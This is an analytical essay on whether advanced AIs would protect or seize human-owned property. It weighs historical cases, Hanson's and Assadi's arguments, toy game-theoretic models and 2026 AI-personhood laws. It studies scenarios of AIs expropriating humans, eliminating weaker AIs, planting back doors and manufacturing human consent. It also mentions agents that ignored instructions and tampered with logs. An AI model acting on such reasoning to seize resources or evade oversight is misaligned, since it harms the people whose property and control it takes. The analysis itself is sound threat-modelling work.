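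A reader of Barnett's essay raised a different problem with the analogy. Aristocrats lost their share of wealth largely because other people earned wages and saved them. AIs might earn barely enough to cover their running costs, because anyone could make more copies of them. The human share would then shrink more slowly. Barnett replied that AIs could earn more than their running costs for a while, before there were enough of them to push wages down. If the human share did shrink more slowly, idle owners would also remain worth robbing for longer.

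### Who was paid, and why

These cases are not a representative sample. Historians write less often about owners who keep receiving their income than about those who lost it dramatically, like the samurai and the princes. The British government paid interest for generations on bonds with no fixed repayment date, some of which dated back to eighteenth-century debts, and redeemed the last of them in 2015. Inflation had by then destroyed most of their original value, but nobody had confiscated them. Retired people and royal families also live on claims or traditions that outlast any work they did. But communist governments seized large estates across much of eastern Europe after 1945, so Britain's landowners fared better than many others.

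Even so, outright killing was not the usual outcome in these cases. Japan, India and Britain left nearly all of their former stipend-holders, princes and landowners alive, and most kept some property. China at first treated its business owners the same way. China's landlords fared far worse, and many of Russia's rentiers fled abroad or died in the hardship of the civil war.

The payments differed much more than the owners' usefulness did. Samurai, who could rebel, received bonds worth between five and fourteen years' income. Britain's owners of coal royalties, who had friends and relations in Parliament, received fifteen years' income in full. India's princes received nothing, although their purses cost the country very little. By December 1971 they could no longer block a two-thirds majority. Chinese businessmen could run their factories badly or not at all, but China's landlords had nobody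 left to defend them after the communists won the civil war.

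## Would AIs spare human property to protect their own?

British voters who owned a house or had some savings helped to protect the great landowners because they had property of their own to lose. Some writers expect AIs that own property to protect human owners for the same reason. An AI that helped to take a widow's shares would show every other AI that owners can lose their shares, and its own might be taken next. This precedent could threaten the AI's shares whether or not the widow did anything useful.

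### Hanson's retirees

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued this since 1994. In an essay from that year, which he quotes in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he asks why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight. They could if they acted together, but blond people might be the victims next week, and some of their best friends are tall. Hanson says the same of retired people and the idle rich, whom everyone else could easily rob.

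A majority that wanted to rob such a group would first have to organise itself, and the victims would have to own enough to justify the effort. One robbery would make the next easier to organise and make everybody feel less safe. Victims with many ties to the rest of society would also hear of the plan early, and could retaliate against whoever proposed it or suggest another target. Hanson admits that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advises bringing new kinds of minds fully into ordinary law and trade.

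In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A pensioner needs the locals not to rob her, but she doesn't need them to want her skills or share her values. Hanson thinks human property could be safe for a long time if robots used the same law with people as they used among themselves. The law must be shared, because robots with a separate law for humans could break it without weakening their own.

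Hanson later applied the idea to emulations, or ems, which are computer copies of particular human brains. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a person. Its career would feel like a century or two but take five to ten weeks of human time. By then its mind would be too inflexible to compete, and it could retire to a slower life. Humans would live on their investments in the em economy. Hanson expects retired ems to be allies of humans, because a war or revolution among the ems would threaten both.

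### Alaska and war communism

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that even an AI with no interest in people would defend property in general once it owned some. Unlike Salib and Goldstein (2026), he does not rely on AIs wanting human labour. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska, whose non-federal property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a war. He accepts that Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the states hold back mainly because a seizure would make everyone else fear for their own property, and so work and invest less.

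A trillion dollars shared among about 340 million other Americans is only about $3,000 each. Someone who owns $200,000 would lose as much, on average, if the chance of losing it all rose by 1.5 percentage points. So the example fits only a future in which humans own a small part of the economy. Filan also pointed out that his position is much like an Alaskan's. A rule that allowed Americans to rob Alaska could easily extend to Wyoming, but AIs could write a rule that covered only humans.

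Assadi's historical example is war communism, the Bolshevik policy from 1918 to 1921 of nationalising industry without compensation, taking peasants' produce and suppressing private trade. According to figures he gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Russia had also just left a world war and was fighting a civil war, so confiscation cannot have caused the whole collapse.

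The larger difficulty is that the Bolsheviks took from people who were working. A peasant who expects the state to take his grain sows less, as Olson's theory of roving bandits predicts. We can infer little from this about what would happen if a government took property only from people who produced nothing.

Japan's land reform is a closer test. Between 1947 and 1950 the government, under American occupation, made landlords sell about a third of the country's farmland, mostly to the tenants who already worked it. Inflation made the fixed prices almost worthless. Farm output did not collapse, and Japanese companies invested heavily in the following decade. Families could usually keep land they farmed themselves, so most other owners had little reason to fear losing their own property. The new owners also had more reason to work hard, which would not be true of AIs that already worked as well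 as they could.

### Who would be next?

In their interview, Assadi asked Filan to imagine three grades of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. All three do useful work and humans do none. If AIs took the humans' property, the A-grade AIs would notice that they were the weakest group left.

Filan replied that the AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing, which would spare the A-grade AIs. Assadi answered that better AIs would one day replace the A-grade AIs, which would then live on savings like the human owners. He said such a rule would therefore be bad for them, as it would be for anyone who plans to retire.

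This answer requires AIs to keep improving after humans have stopped working. Filan found that plausible, though he could imagine a distant point at which nobody could improve AIs any further. Assadi thought AIs might lose their jobs even then, because fashions change. For example, the AI best at making one kind of toy bracelet would be idle once children wanted another kind.

Filan then supposed that the best AIs made up 60 per cent of the workforce and would never become obsolete. Assadi said they would still have to deal with the other 40 per cent, who might refuse to work for the old wage after seeing what happened to the humans. Filan suggested that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors cannot copy themselves. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could wreck theirs before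 anyone took them. Small AIs might also remain the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, in which case the best AIs would have to replace the ones they killed.

Assadi's point about wages is promising because wage demands could restrain even an AI that has nothing to fear for itself. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and the weaker AIs earn 20 of them. If they demand a tenth more pay after a seizure, the best AIs lose 2 units a year, so they gain nothing by taking human property that yields less than 2 units a year. Because this loss recurs every year, it would deter even a patient AI, as yearly sabotage would.

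Workers can hold out for more pay only if they can afford to refuse the job. If copying AIs kept their wages close to the cost of running them, as a reader of Barnett's essay suggested, AIs could not refuse work for long. They would also have no savings to lose, so seeing human property seized might not frighten them at all.

### A small model

Assadi's argument about obsolescence can also be quantified. Suppose humans own a share h of all property, and AIs can seize it at no cost and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Suppose also that they follow Filan's rule that whoever produces nothing loses everything, and that later AIs apply the same rule to them. Let n be the number of years before a particular AI becomes obsolete, and d its discount factor, as in Thompson's model.

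For every unit of yearly income the AI would have after the seizure, it has 1 − h now. If it spares the humans, it keeps that for ever, which is worth (1 − h)/(1 − d). If it joins the seizure, it gets a full unit each year, but only for n years, which is worth (1 − d^n)/(1 − d). Sparing the humans is at least as good for the AI when

h ≤ d^n.

The table applies this to the three grades, with invented dates for their obsolescence.

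| Grade of AI | Years until obsolete | Largest human share it would spare, d = 0.9 | Largest human share it would spare, d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 35% | 90% |
| B | 30 | 4% | 74% |
| C | never | 0% | 0% |

Patience makes robbery less attractive here, because a patient AI cares more about the years when it will be idle itself. It had the opposite effect in the case of the power station discussed earlier, because the stolen income never stopped. The figures for grade B are somewhat too high, since B-grade AIs would also share in the A-grade AIs' property when those AIs became obsolete.

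The humans are safe if the AIs that want to spare them can stop the others. But the newest AIs would probably be the strongest, and they would also have the longest time before they became obsolete. The most powerful AIs would therefore tend to have the least reason to worry about losing their own property.

The model also assumes that AIs are certain to apply the rule to one another. Suppose instead that an AI's property is safe if it spares the humans, and that a seizure creates a probability q that it will lose everything on becoming obsolete. The condition becomes

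h ≤ q·d^n.

At d = 0.99, an A-grade AI that was certain of losing its property would spare humans who owned up to 90 per cent of everything. If it thought the chance was only 5 per cent, it would spare them only if they owned no more than 4.5 per cent. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AIs would see the robbery of humans as a sign that they could be robbed too.

### AIs with nothing to fear

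An AI that never becomes obsolete, or that can keep upgrading itself, is in the position of grade C. Assadi asked why people couldn't upgrade themselves too, perhaps as emulations. Filan thought this would be harder, because engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, but brains did not evolve to be. If human upgrades worked well enough, people could work again and regain the older protection of being useful.

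Some AIs might not mind becoming obsolete. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has no reason to care who makes them. It would lose nothing by retiring if a successor with the same aim received its property. Copies of one model might see each other this way. Assadi's argument works only if AIs want to keep their property themselves, or expect it to go to others with different aims.

Assadi accepts that property rights would not restrain a single AI that could do everything alone, since it would have nobody to alarm. He thinks such an AI would probably have to come from a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without waiting for new chips. In models of this process, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. He thinks r is about as likely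 as not to have been above 1 in recent years, but he expects lower returns once computing power and outside data stop growing, and puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. He calls the estimates of r extremely noisy, so this figure is little more than an informed guess.

Near-perfect coordination would have the same effect, because AIs that could always agree would not need property law to keep the peace. Assadi doubts that AIs could coordinate this well. They would have reasons to hide their real strength and would find it hard to bind their future selves, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. They might build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement between its makers, but one side could hide a back door in it. These are good reasons to doubt that AIs could do without property law altogether, but they would need much less agreement to keep that law for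 themselves and drop it for humans.

Assadi also points out that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, though he may never understand how the company works. But Amazon would face police and courts if it tried. Human owners would need some group of AIs to protect their property in the same way.

### Are human owners like retired people?

In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson describes a talk he gave to about 70 retired people. Many of them thought only empathy stops younger people from killing them and taking their things. He thinks they overlooked the economic reasons.

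Both explanations may be right. Workers expect to be old one day, and this is the motive Assadi hopes AIs will have. Workers also love their parents and might have to support them if somebody took their pensions, and pensioners vote. AIs might have no parents and no need to please human voters, and they would share the workers' concern for their own future only if they expected to stop being useful. Assadi also wondered whether AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, but he did not want to rest his case on it. Filan thought AIs' makers would prefer AIs without that wish.

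Pensions are not always safe even when workers expect to retire. Late in 2010, Hungary's government told about three million members of private pension funds to move their savings to the state or lose future rights to a state pension. Nearly all of them moved their savings. This was milder than theft, because they were still promised an income in old age. But Hungary's many workers who expected to retire did not stop the transfer, and voters re-elected the same government in 2014.

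*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, concedes that the safety of old people is weak evidence for the power of law, because kindness could explain it. It gives two reasons law could hold that don't depend on human feelings. People plotting to rob a minority have to recruit a majority before somebody reports them, and once they succeed, everyone should expect it to happen again. The post suggests looking at groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities, and guesses that law protects even them to some extent.

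Medieval Jews were one such group, and other people's fear of being next did little to protect them. When the king expelled the Jews from England in 1290, English landowners did not worry that he might expel them too. In France, rich outsiders and financiers did have reason to worry. Philip IV expelled the Jews in 1306, arrested the Templars, a rich religious order that handled royal money, in 1307, and expelled the Italian bankers in 1311, taking property each time. One seizure followed another, as Hanson would expect, but only against these groups, and most French landowners kept their estates.

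### A small risk repeated

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans will become the retirees of an em economy. His colleague Bryan Caplan objected that ems would live through millennia in a single human year. He calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance would be around 40 per cent per human year, which is correct if there are about a hundred generations a year.

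Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee. He expects the age of em to last only a year or two, and says he can predict little about what follows. Caplan answered that his own argument implied humans would probably be wiped out within about a year, and asked Hanson what was wrong with it.

A 40 per cent risk in a year is less than an even chance, and a hundred generations may be too many to assume for that year. If ems run a thousand times faster than people and a generation lasts 25 of their years, a human year contains 40 generations, and the risk is about 18 per cent. Caplan also made up the 0.5 per cent, and he assumes that the risk in each generation doesn't depend on what earlier ones did. If the first few generations built institutions that made seizure very difficult, the risk of seizure would be smaller in later generations.

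His objection is still serious. If a human year spans 40 generations of ems, keeping the danger below 1 per cent for that year would require a risk of less than about 1 in 4,000 per generation. A year would be like a thousand years to the ems, and few if any human legal systems have protected one group of owners for that long. The same problem would arise with any other AIs that thought and changed their institutions much faster than people do.

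Filan raised a similar worry that doesn't depend on speed. Each of many AIs might have a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing something from humans, and after the first seizure the others would have less reason to hold back. With a hundred AIs deciding independently, the chance of at least one seizure is 39 per cent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the whole system. They would have a selfish reason to do so only if they thought theft from humans put their own property at risk.

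### Property rights for some

In the southern United States before the Civil War, courts protected the land, debts and contracts of free white people while treating nearly four million enslaved people as property. White owners did not conclude that they might be enslaved next. Slavery in America lasted more than two centuries, so a legal system can deny property rights to one group for a long time without making everyone else's property insecure.

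People close to the dividing line had more to fear. In 1859 Arkansas ordered its free Black residents to leave by the start of 1860 or face enslavement. Lawmakers had extended slavery's reach to the people they could most easily group with those already enslaved, while white owners remained safe. If AIs drew a similar line between themselves and humans, emulated humans might have reason to worry, but an A-grade AI might not.

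*Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that if the line between victims and robbers is obvious enough, the robbery may look like a special case, and nobody will expect another. It proposes blurring the line by having many kinds of robots, mixtures of robot and human, and the same laws for all of them. This might help, but AIs could still tell which shareholders were ordinary humans, the owners who would need protection.

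Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war. He thinks AIs would be most likely to unite against people if people denied them rights, since slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people. Giving AIs rights would remove that grievance, but an AI could still turn against people simply because it wanted more resources.

Slavery also differs from the case of human owners. Slaveholders wanted labour, which idle human owners could not supply. Enslaved people had never securely owned property under the law that excluded them, whereas humans would have owned property under the same law as AIs for decades. Assadi thinks this shared history would make a large difference.

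### Conquest in India and Tasmania

Assadi argues that conquerors have seldom taken everything, even from much weaker peoples. He notes that the British did not confiscate all property in India, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But he often explains similar cases by saying that restraint was useful to the conquerors. He told Filan that Spain gave the Aztec royal family noble status because this made Mexico easier to run, and that the Mongols dropped a plan to turn China into pasture because taxing the Chinese was a better idea. In India, too, the princes kept order and collected taxes in territories the British would otherwise have had to govern themselves.

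The fear of being next did matter in India. The East India Company annexed several states in the years before 1857, including Awadh in 1856, and the annexations helped provoke a great rebellion. The British crown then took over from the company and promised to respect the princes' rights. But the people alarmed by the annexations had soldiers, and the British needed the loyalty of the remaining princes. Independent India needed the princes much less, and stopped its payments to them in 1971.

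Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited the takers. He says rising seas cut the islanders off about 12,000 years ago, and they gradually lost much of their technology. British settlers killed many of them in the early nineteenth century, and the colony moved the few who remained to a smaller island, where most died. He believes there was no authority the settlers could have negotiated with. That is doubtful, because in 1831 a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded several Aboriginal leaders to stop fighting by making promises that the colony did not keep.

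Assadi gave two reasons why human owners should fare better than the Tasmanians. The gap in ability between AIs and people would start out smaller, and they would share a property system. Filan said the gap would presumably become that large one day. Assadi agreed, but expected people and AIs to have shared the same system for a very long time by then.

The Cherokees of Georgia had some of that protection. They had treaties with the United States, modern farms and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. The federal government drove most of them out in 1838 anyway. Assadi blames racism and the failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that the expulsion was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and the later wars against them became more costly. The precedent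 did hurt the United States, but in its dealings with other Native American nations. The white Georgians who won Cherokee land in a state lottery had little reason to fear that the government would take it from them next.

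## Could AIs need humans to make their rule or their titles legitimate?

Before the United States drove out the Cherokees, it wanted them to sign a treaty giving up their land so that the seizure would be lawful, but it needed very few signatures. The Cherokees' elected government refused. In December 1835 about twenty other Cherokees, who had no authority from that government, signed a treaty at New Echota in Georgia. Thousands of Cherokees petitioned against it, but the Senate ratified it by a single vote.

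Likewise, AIs that did all the work might still want legitimacy from humans. Legitimacy covers several things. Legal title is ownership that courts and registries accept. Consent is people's willingness to obey a ruler because they think he has a right to rule. Recognition here means other AIs' acceptance of an AI's claim to own something. An owner who supplied any of these would be useful without working.

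### Who can own things in 2026

An AI cannot legally own a power station today. The law lets people, companies and public bodies hold property, so an AI that earns money needs one of them to hold that money.

The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that stop government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. They did so in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that, according to the legislation-tracking site FastDemocracy, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the word "person" in the state's code. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action on it after 21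 April.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill that has not become law, would bar AIs from owning property, including land, bank accounts and digital assets. Whatever an AI earned would belong to the person or company responsible for developing or running it. The bill would also void any appointment of an AI as a company director or manager.

The Tennessee sponsors of these measures worried about AI chief executives and about candidates who tried to run chatbots for public office, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. None of these sponsors was trying to protect idle owners. California has tackled the problem of blaming AI without defining "person". Since January 2026, someone who developed or used an AI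 cannot defend a lawsuit there by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). So one thing human owners currently provide is someone who can be sued.

### Companies without people

Delaware, where most of America's largest companies have their legal home, may soon make humans less necessary to companies. Directors of a Delaware corporation must be human (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). According to Government Technology, the state's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks an AI probably could not set up a limited liability company there either, because the rules contain various "human touches". In July 2026 she and the head of a legal software company announced a plan for a new kind of company without those touches, called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez,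 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*).

An AI would manage an AIC, which could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The AIC would need no directors or employees, but according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Fasken, it would need a member, roughly a shareholder, to put in the capital. That member could be another company. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would admit only legal entities formed in Delaware to the trial. Each would have to name an individual as its contact and swear that it can shut its AI down. Legislators may take up the bill in January 2027.

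Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced "non-human corporations" in June 2026, but his bill requires a human administrator to supervise each one (CNA, *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*). It also requires a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*). It was still a bill in late September (Pessarini, 2026, *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*).

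Arbel and colleagues would also keep a human owner. Their "A-corp" is a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. Everything it did would carry a digital certificate, so that a court could trace an AI's actions to the company and then to a person. The certificate would still identify the company if it had no human owner, but the court could then pursue only the company's assets.

Some lawyers think existing law may allow a company that no human owns or runs. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement putting software in charge of it, and then resign as its last member. Others doubt that courts would accept this.

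In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter whose ownership records have disappeared but which still gathers articles, sends them out and collects payments. Fagan wants the newsletter to have an owner mainly so that it pays tax and somebody invests in it. If it can be traced to its maker, the maker would own it. Otherwise, if it runs on a large provider's servers, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody would usually become the owner. He expects ownership to become more provisional as automation spreads, with the law assigning it to whoever will use the property efficiently. If AIs applied that test to power stations, idle human owners would tend to lose them.

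If humans disappeared while these laws were in force, AIs could no longer prove ownership in court or sell land through a registry, provided that judges, registrars and banks cared about the missing owner. After full automation, they would be AIs too and could change the rule. The law has already let monasteries and companies own property, and in 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave a river legal rights. AIs might not need to take over a legislature to get the rule changed. Company fees and taxes supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Fasken thinks a state might allow AI companies mainly for the money.

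### Whose consent?

In a 1741 essay, the philosopher David Hume asked why the many submit so easily to the few, even though the many are stronger. He concluded that government rests on opinion. A tyrant might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his soldiers that they should follow him.

Robot soldiers would remove most of this constraint. AIs would not need human troops, tax collectors or clerks, so human disobedience would matter only if people could do damage. AIs of this kind would also not need human consent to rule if there were no humans left to govern.

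AIs that cared about human approval for its own sake would lose something without it. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the AI company Anthropic observes that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures, as a soldier or an official might. If such training worked and lasted, AIs would provide the check that Hume thought soldiers provided. The training does not yet work reliably. Fasken mentions recent incidents in which AI agents ignored instructions and tampered with logs.

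Even AIs that sincerely wanted human approval might not protect idle owners. Most people own little capital, and a majority might vote to divide up what the rich own, as Indian voters backed the government that ended the princes' payments. An AI that respected such a vote would carry out the expropriation and could consider it legitimate.

AIs could also produce approval themselves. They might persuade people, raise children who never think of objecting, or give themselves the vote and soon outnumber human voters. An AI that wanted the free agreement of the people now alive would reject all of these methods, but then its values would already give it enough reason to spare humans.

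### Titles as a way to avoid fights

AIs might keep human titles because they need some way to settle who owns what. The biologist John Maynard Smith showed how a rule about ownership can prevent fights between animals that have no courts. Suppose two AIs of equal strength want a power station worth V. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers damage C. Each can then expect

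(V − C)/2.

If V is 100 and C is 300, that is −100. If both follow the rule that the registered owner fights for the station and the other AI gives way, the owner gets 100 and the other gets nothing. The other would get −100 by fighting, so neither gains by breaking the rule. Any other difference that both can see would work as well as registration.

Inherited human titles would give AIs a convenient difference for settling who owns what. By Assadi's account, AIs and humans would have shared one property system for decades, so the register would already cover nearly everything, and no AI would have written it to favour itself. If the AIs took the humans' property, they would have to decide which AI gets each piece. If two AIs could not agree and fought over the station, each would expect to lose 100, so both would do better to leave it with its human owner.

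This is the most promising form of the argument from legitimacy, because it could protect every owner on the register. The argument fails if the AIs find a rule for dividing the property. One obvious rule is that each AI keeps whatever it already manages for a human, much as Japan's land reform sold most of the land to the tenants who farmed it. The AI that ran the station would then gain 100, and the others would have no better claim.

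AIs could also keep using the register of titles without the human owners listed in it. In July 1964, African heads of state met in Cairo and pledged to respect the borders their countries had at independence. European powers had drawn most of those borders with little regard for the people living there. All but a few governments accepted them anyway, because any other borders would have invited new disputes. They kept the borders even though the colonial rulers had left most of the continent by then.

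Like the fear of precedent, the need for recognition would not restrain a single AI much stronger than the rest.

### Kings kept for their name

People who held the real power have sometimes kept a powerless king because his name made their orders lawful. The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in much of what is now France and western Germany, until their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, took control in the late seventh century. Einhard, a biographer of Charlemagne, writes that the last Merovingian king owned a single small estate, sat on his throne with long hair and a beard, and gave ambassadors the answers his mayor had taught him. Einhard was writing for the family that replaced these kings, so he probably exaggerated.

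For a while the mayors did need the Merovingian name. About a century before the dynasty fell, a mayor called Grimoald put his own son on a Frankish throne, and rival nobles had Grimoald killed. When a king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel was strong enough to leave the throne empty. After Charles died, his sons faced revolts and installed another Merovingian, Childeric III, in 743.

One of those sons, Pippin, then asked Pope Zachary whether it was right that the kings of the Franks had no power. According to the Frankish royal annals, Zachary answered that it was better to call the man who had the power king. In 751 Pippin took the crown and sent Childeric to a monastery. Some historians doubt that this exchange happened, because the annalist wrote about forty years later for Pippin's family. But the next pope, who wanted Frankish soldiers against the Lombards in Italy, came to Francia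 and anointed Pippin in 754.

Japan's imperial family lasted much longer. Military rulers called shoguns governed most of the country, with interruptions, from the end of the twelfth century until 1867, and the family outlasted them. Individual emperors were less secure. In 1221 a retired emperor tried to overthrow the shogun's government and failed. The government exiled him and replaced the reigning emperor, a small child, with a relative. The dynasty's name did not always bring in money, either. Go-Kashiwabara, who became emperor in 1500, waited 21 years for his enthronement ceremony because the court could not pay for it.

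The most likely explanation for the difference is that Pippin could get legitimacy from the pope, who had enough religious authority to approve a new dynasty and reasons to do so. In Japan the emperor's authority rested on his supposed descent from the sun goddess, and nobody had comparable authority to give the throne to another family. The retired shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu did accept the title "King of Japan" from the Chinese emperor in 1402, but many Japanese disapproved, and his son broke off relations with China.

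Japan's emperors also appointed each new shogun, so the shoguns continued to need them. Granting a title only once protects the grantor much less. In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II, who had lost control of his capital, granted the East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year, but it stopped paying within a decade and went on collecting the taxes.

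A law that let AIs own property in their own names would be a grant of this kind, since AIs would not need human owners to renew it. Under laws like Tennessee's, AIs keep needing human or corporate owners, but only while somebody can stop AIs from repealing or ignoring those laws. Two dynasties and a trading company are also only three cases on which to base a general rule.

A figurehead is dangerous to a ruler if rivals can claim to act in the figurehead's name. In 1868 the shogun's enemies overthrew his family in the name of the young emperor. AIs that feared something similar might keep human figureheads under guard, or decide they would be safer without any.

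### How many signatures?

In the 1990s, residents of Sark, an island of about 600 people in the English Channel, charged fees to act as directors on paper of companies that other people ran from elsewhere, often to avoid tax. A 1998 review for the British government put the number of directorships at about 15,000. Three residents appeared to hold at least 1,600 each.

AI companies could have even fewer people behind them. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that such companies would cost almost nothing to create, so owners could split their business among many companies with little capital in each. Zucca worries that accident victims would find little to claim. But if one person can own any number of companies, AIs that need human owners on paper do not need many of them.

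Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that companies run only by machines would move humanity towards losing power, and they want natural persons to control AI systems. A Sark director, who only lends a name, would not meet that standard. If humans really did control the AIs, owners would have little need for the protection that comes from being useful to the AIs.

A human who signed for AIs might live comfortably without controlling anything. In the eighteenth century the shogun's government set aside land yielding about 30,000 koku a year for the imperial house, while the shogun's own lands yielded about four million. (A koku is roughly the rice one person eats in a year.) But Japan had only one imperial family. Almost any adult could sign for an AI company, and with billions of people to choose from, AIs would probably pay very little for a signature.

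## Would an AI economy miss human customers?

Human owners might also be useful to AIs as customers. Reich (2026), in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, reports that people who work on AI have no answer when he asks who will buy their products after AI has destroyed millions of jobs. Reich, a former American labour secretary, is worried about workers, but idle owners could raise the same question in their own defence, because the AIs' factories would seem to have nobody to sell to if AIs took everything people owned.

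The economist Thomas Malthus made this defence of idle owners in 1820. He argued that a country needs landlords and other people who consume without producing, because otherwise manufacturers could not sell everything they make. David Ricardo replied that a fire in the manufacturer's warehouse would be just as useful, since it would also get rid of the goods.

### Thirty units out of a hundred

Suppose a fully automated economy makes 100 units of goods a year, leaving aside anything people make for one another. Humans own shares and land that entitle them to 30 units, and AIs get the other 70. Each year AI-run firms pay the owners 30 in dividends and rent, and the owners spend it all on food, houses and holidays from those firms. The firms end the year with as much money as they started with, and the owners have consumed 30 units of goods.

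| Each year | Humans keep their claims | AIs cancel the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 100 |
| Money AI firms pay to human owners | 30 | 0 |
| Money human owners spend at AI firms | 30 | 0 |
| Goods that humans use | 30 | 0 |
| Goods that AIs use | 70 | 100 |

If AIs cancel the claims, the firms lose 30 in sales but also stop paying out 30. A shopkeeper who gives a woman £30 every Monday and sells her £30 of groceries every Tuesday gains nothing from her business. The AIs may not want restaurant meals, but they could use the land, electricity and robots that produce them to make something else, such as solar panels. Even if the switch permanently lost half the value, they would have 15 more units a year than before.

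Unlike idle owners, customers who work pay with what they produce. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, illustrates this with Joe, who makes shoes, and Sally, who makes pizza. Each can buy from the other because each has made something to sell. If Sally leaves, Joe loses both a customer and the pizza she made. An idle owner pays with a claim on what others have made, so her suppliers don't lose any goods of hers when she leaves.

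### Losing one market

A cruise company would miss human customers, because its ships are of little use to anyone else. But an economy as a whole would lose its market only if nobody had a use for the other things its land, machines and workers could make.

Tokyo lost many of its best customers in the 1860s. Until 1862 the shogun required Japan's lords to spend alternate years in the city, then called Edo, and to keep their families there. Their households spent taxes from all over the country on the city's goods and services. After the shogun relaxed the rule and then fell from power, most of the lords and their samurai went home. The city's population of about a million fell by almost half, and many shopkeepers and craftsmen lost their livelihoods. But the provinces still grew the rice that had paid for the lords' spending, and by about 1890 Tokyo had more than a million people again.

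By replacing workers with AI, firms can also reduce the customer spending they all depend on. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of N firms that each decide how many workers to replace. Replacing a worker saves the firm s but costs the industry ℓ in lost sales, because the worker has less to spend. The firm bears only its share, ℓ/N.

Suppose there are ten firms, s is 40, ℓ is 60, and installing the AI costs nothing extra. A firm that replaces one worker saves 40 and loses 6 in sales, so it replaces the worker. If all ten firms do this, each saves 40 and loses 60. Every firm can foresee this, but none gains by being the only one to keep its worker.

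An AI thinking of robbing one of its human customers would be in a similar position. It would get all of her income and lose only what she would have spent with it. So even if AIs as a group needed human customers, that need would do little to restrain any individual AI.

The model is also less alarming for an economy of AIs than for one of workers. Its basic version assumes that the firms' owners spend nothing on the industry's goods, so the industry loses any money that moves from workers to owners. The harm shrinks when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of that money on the industry's goods, as AIs that owned firms and bought from one another would.

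### A slump on the way

The accounting example assumes that the economy still makes 100 units after the seizure, but output might fall at first. Firms that had built up inventory and borrowed money to serve people would stop paying their suppliers and lenders, who might then cut back too. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes a similar spiral among human workers, in which layoffs reduce spending and the lost sales push other firms to replace workers with AI.

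In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas gives a numerical example of how bad such a slump could be. Workers receive 60 per cent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. When AI reduces the workers' share to 5 per cent, output falls from 100 to about 52, even though the machines could make more than before.

This version leaves out investment. Normally, when people save more, interest rates fall until firms borrow the savings and spend them on equipment. In Imas's second version, investment would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than half to prevent a slump. If interest rates cannot fall far enough for that, output drops to about 37. Imas thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy, partly because rich people keep finding new things to want and governments would respond.

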